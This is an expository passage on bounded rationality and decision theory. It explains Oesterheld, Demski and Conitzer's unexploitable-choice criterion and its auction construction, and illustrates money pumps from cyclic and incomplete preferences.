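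Coherence can't make up for poor predictions, though. When Reason and colleagues repeated the regression experiment with less noise in the data, the model's estimates of its own uncertainty were badly wrong. The formula based on Q had an excess loss of 0.920, about the same as the 0.929 for random choice. When outcomes arrive quickly, this evidence favours testing accuracy first and using coherence checks to find faults that those tests don't cover. Coherence may be the only available check if outcomes never arrive.

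### Unexploitable choices

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that a bounded agent cannot simply take a logical inductor's probabilities and maximise expected utility, because of claims about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. They therefore apply unexploitability directly to choices.

One of their examples has the same structure as a sentence about its own price. It offers two options. The first pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this same problem and 0 otherwise, so an agent that takes the second option gets nothing. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice. If it chose the first option, it would know that the second was worth 1 and prefer the second; if it chose the second, it would know that the second was worth 0 and prefer the first.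 So no deterministic agent can choose optimally by the standard theory.

In their theory, an agent faces a new set of options each day, chooses one, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what the other options would have paid. It also announces an estimate of its reward. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option each day and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent for a class of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

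- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many days, the agent has tested the hypothesis by following its advice, and the total of rewards minus promises on the test days falls without limit as these days recur.

Suppose one option pays a remote binary digit of π and the other pays a known amount that changes daily. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly that. This promise is always kept, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high as the known amount. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the digit pays more than 0.49 on average, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same holds for promises closer to 0.5. To avoid overestimating, the agent must then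 earn these amounts. It therefore learns to take the digit on almost all days when the known amount is below 0.5 and the known amount when it is higher.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such agents with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the wealth it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, decides what the agent does, and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, whose total grows without limit although the amount handed out per day shrinks to zero. A hypothesis that keeps promising too much runs out of money, but eventually gets another chance. The agent needs more computing time than its hypotheses, but the extra factor can grow as slowly as one likes.

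If an efficient program can always identify an option whose reward is at least some known amount, the agent's average reward in the limit is at least the average of those amounts. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. In the example with two options, the agent learns to take the 0.5 almost every time. Like the logical induction criterion, the theory gives no date by which this will happen. It also accounts for only the current day's reward, so it doesn't cover an agent that should accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow. It is an open question whether the theory's criterion can be strengthened to also imply coherent beliefs.

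### Preferences that no utility function represents

The rewards in this theory, the utilities in the 2ε theorem and the losses in omniprediction are all numbers. Any two numbers can be compared, and their order never forms a cycle, but an agent may be unable to compare some options or may have preferences that do form a cycle. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a cent for each exchange they prefer. In what is called a money pump, a trader can swap their tea for juice, the juice for coffee, and the coffee for tea. They end up with the drink they started with and three cents less, and the trader can begin again.

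Nothing in the example is uncertain, so the victim's beliefs may be perfect. Tests of predictions can't detect the fault if there are no prediction errors. The 2ε theorem doesn't apply either, because it assumes an action with the highest expected utility, and no utility function can rank tea above coffee, coffee above juice and juice above tea.

Incomplete preferences create a different risk. Someone may be unable to rank a job in Paris against one in Rome, even if the Paris salary rises slightly. If they accept any swap they don't consider worse, they may trade the Paris job at the higher salary for the Rome job, and then trade the Rome job for the Paris job at the original salary. They can avoid this by remembering what they gave up and refusing anything worse, but this rule applies to sequences of choices, which tests of single predictions do not cover.
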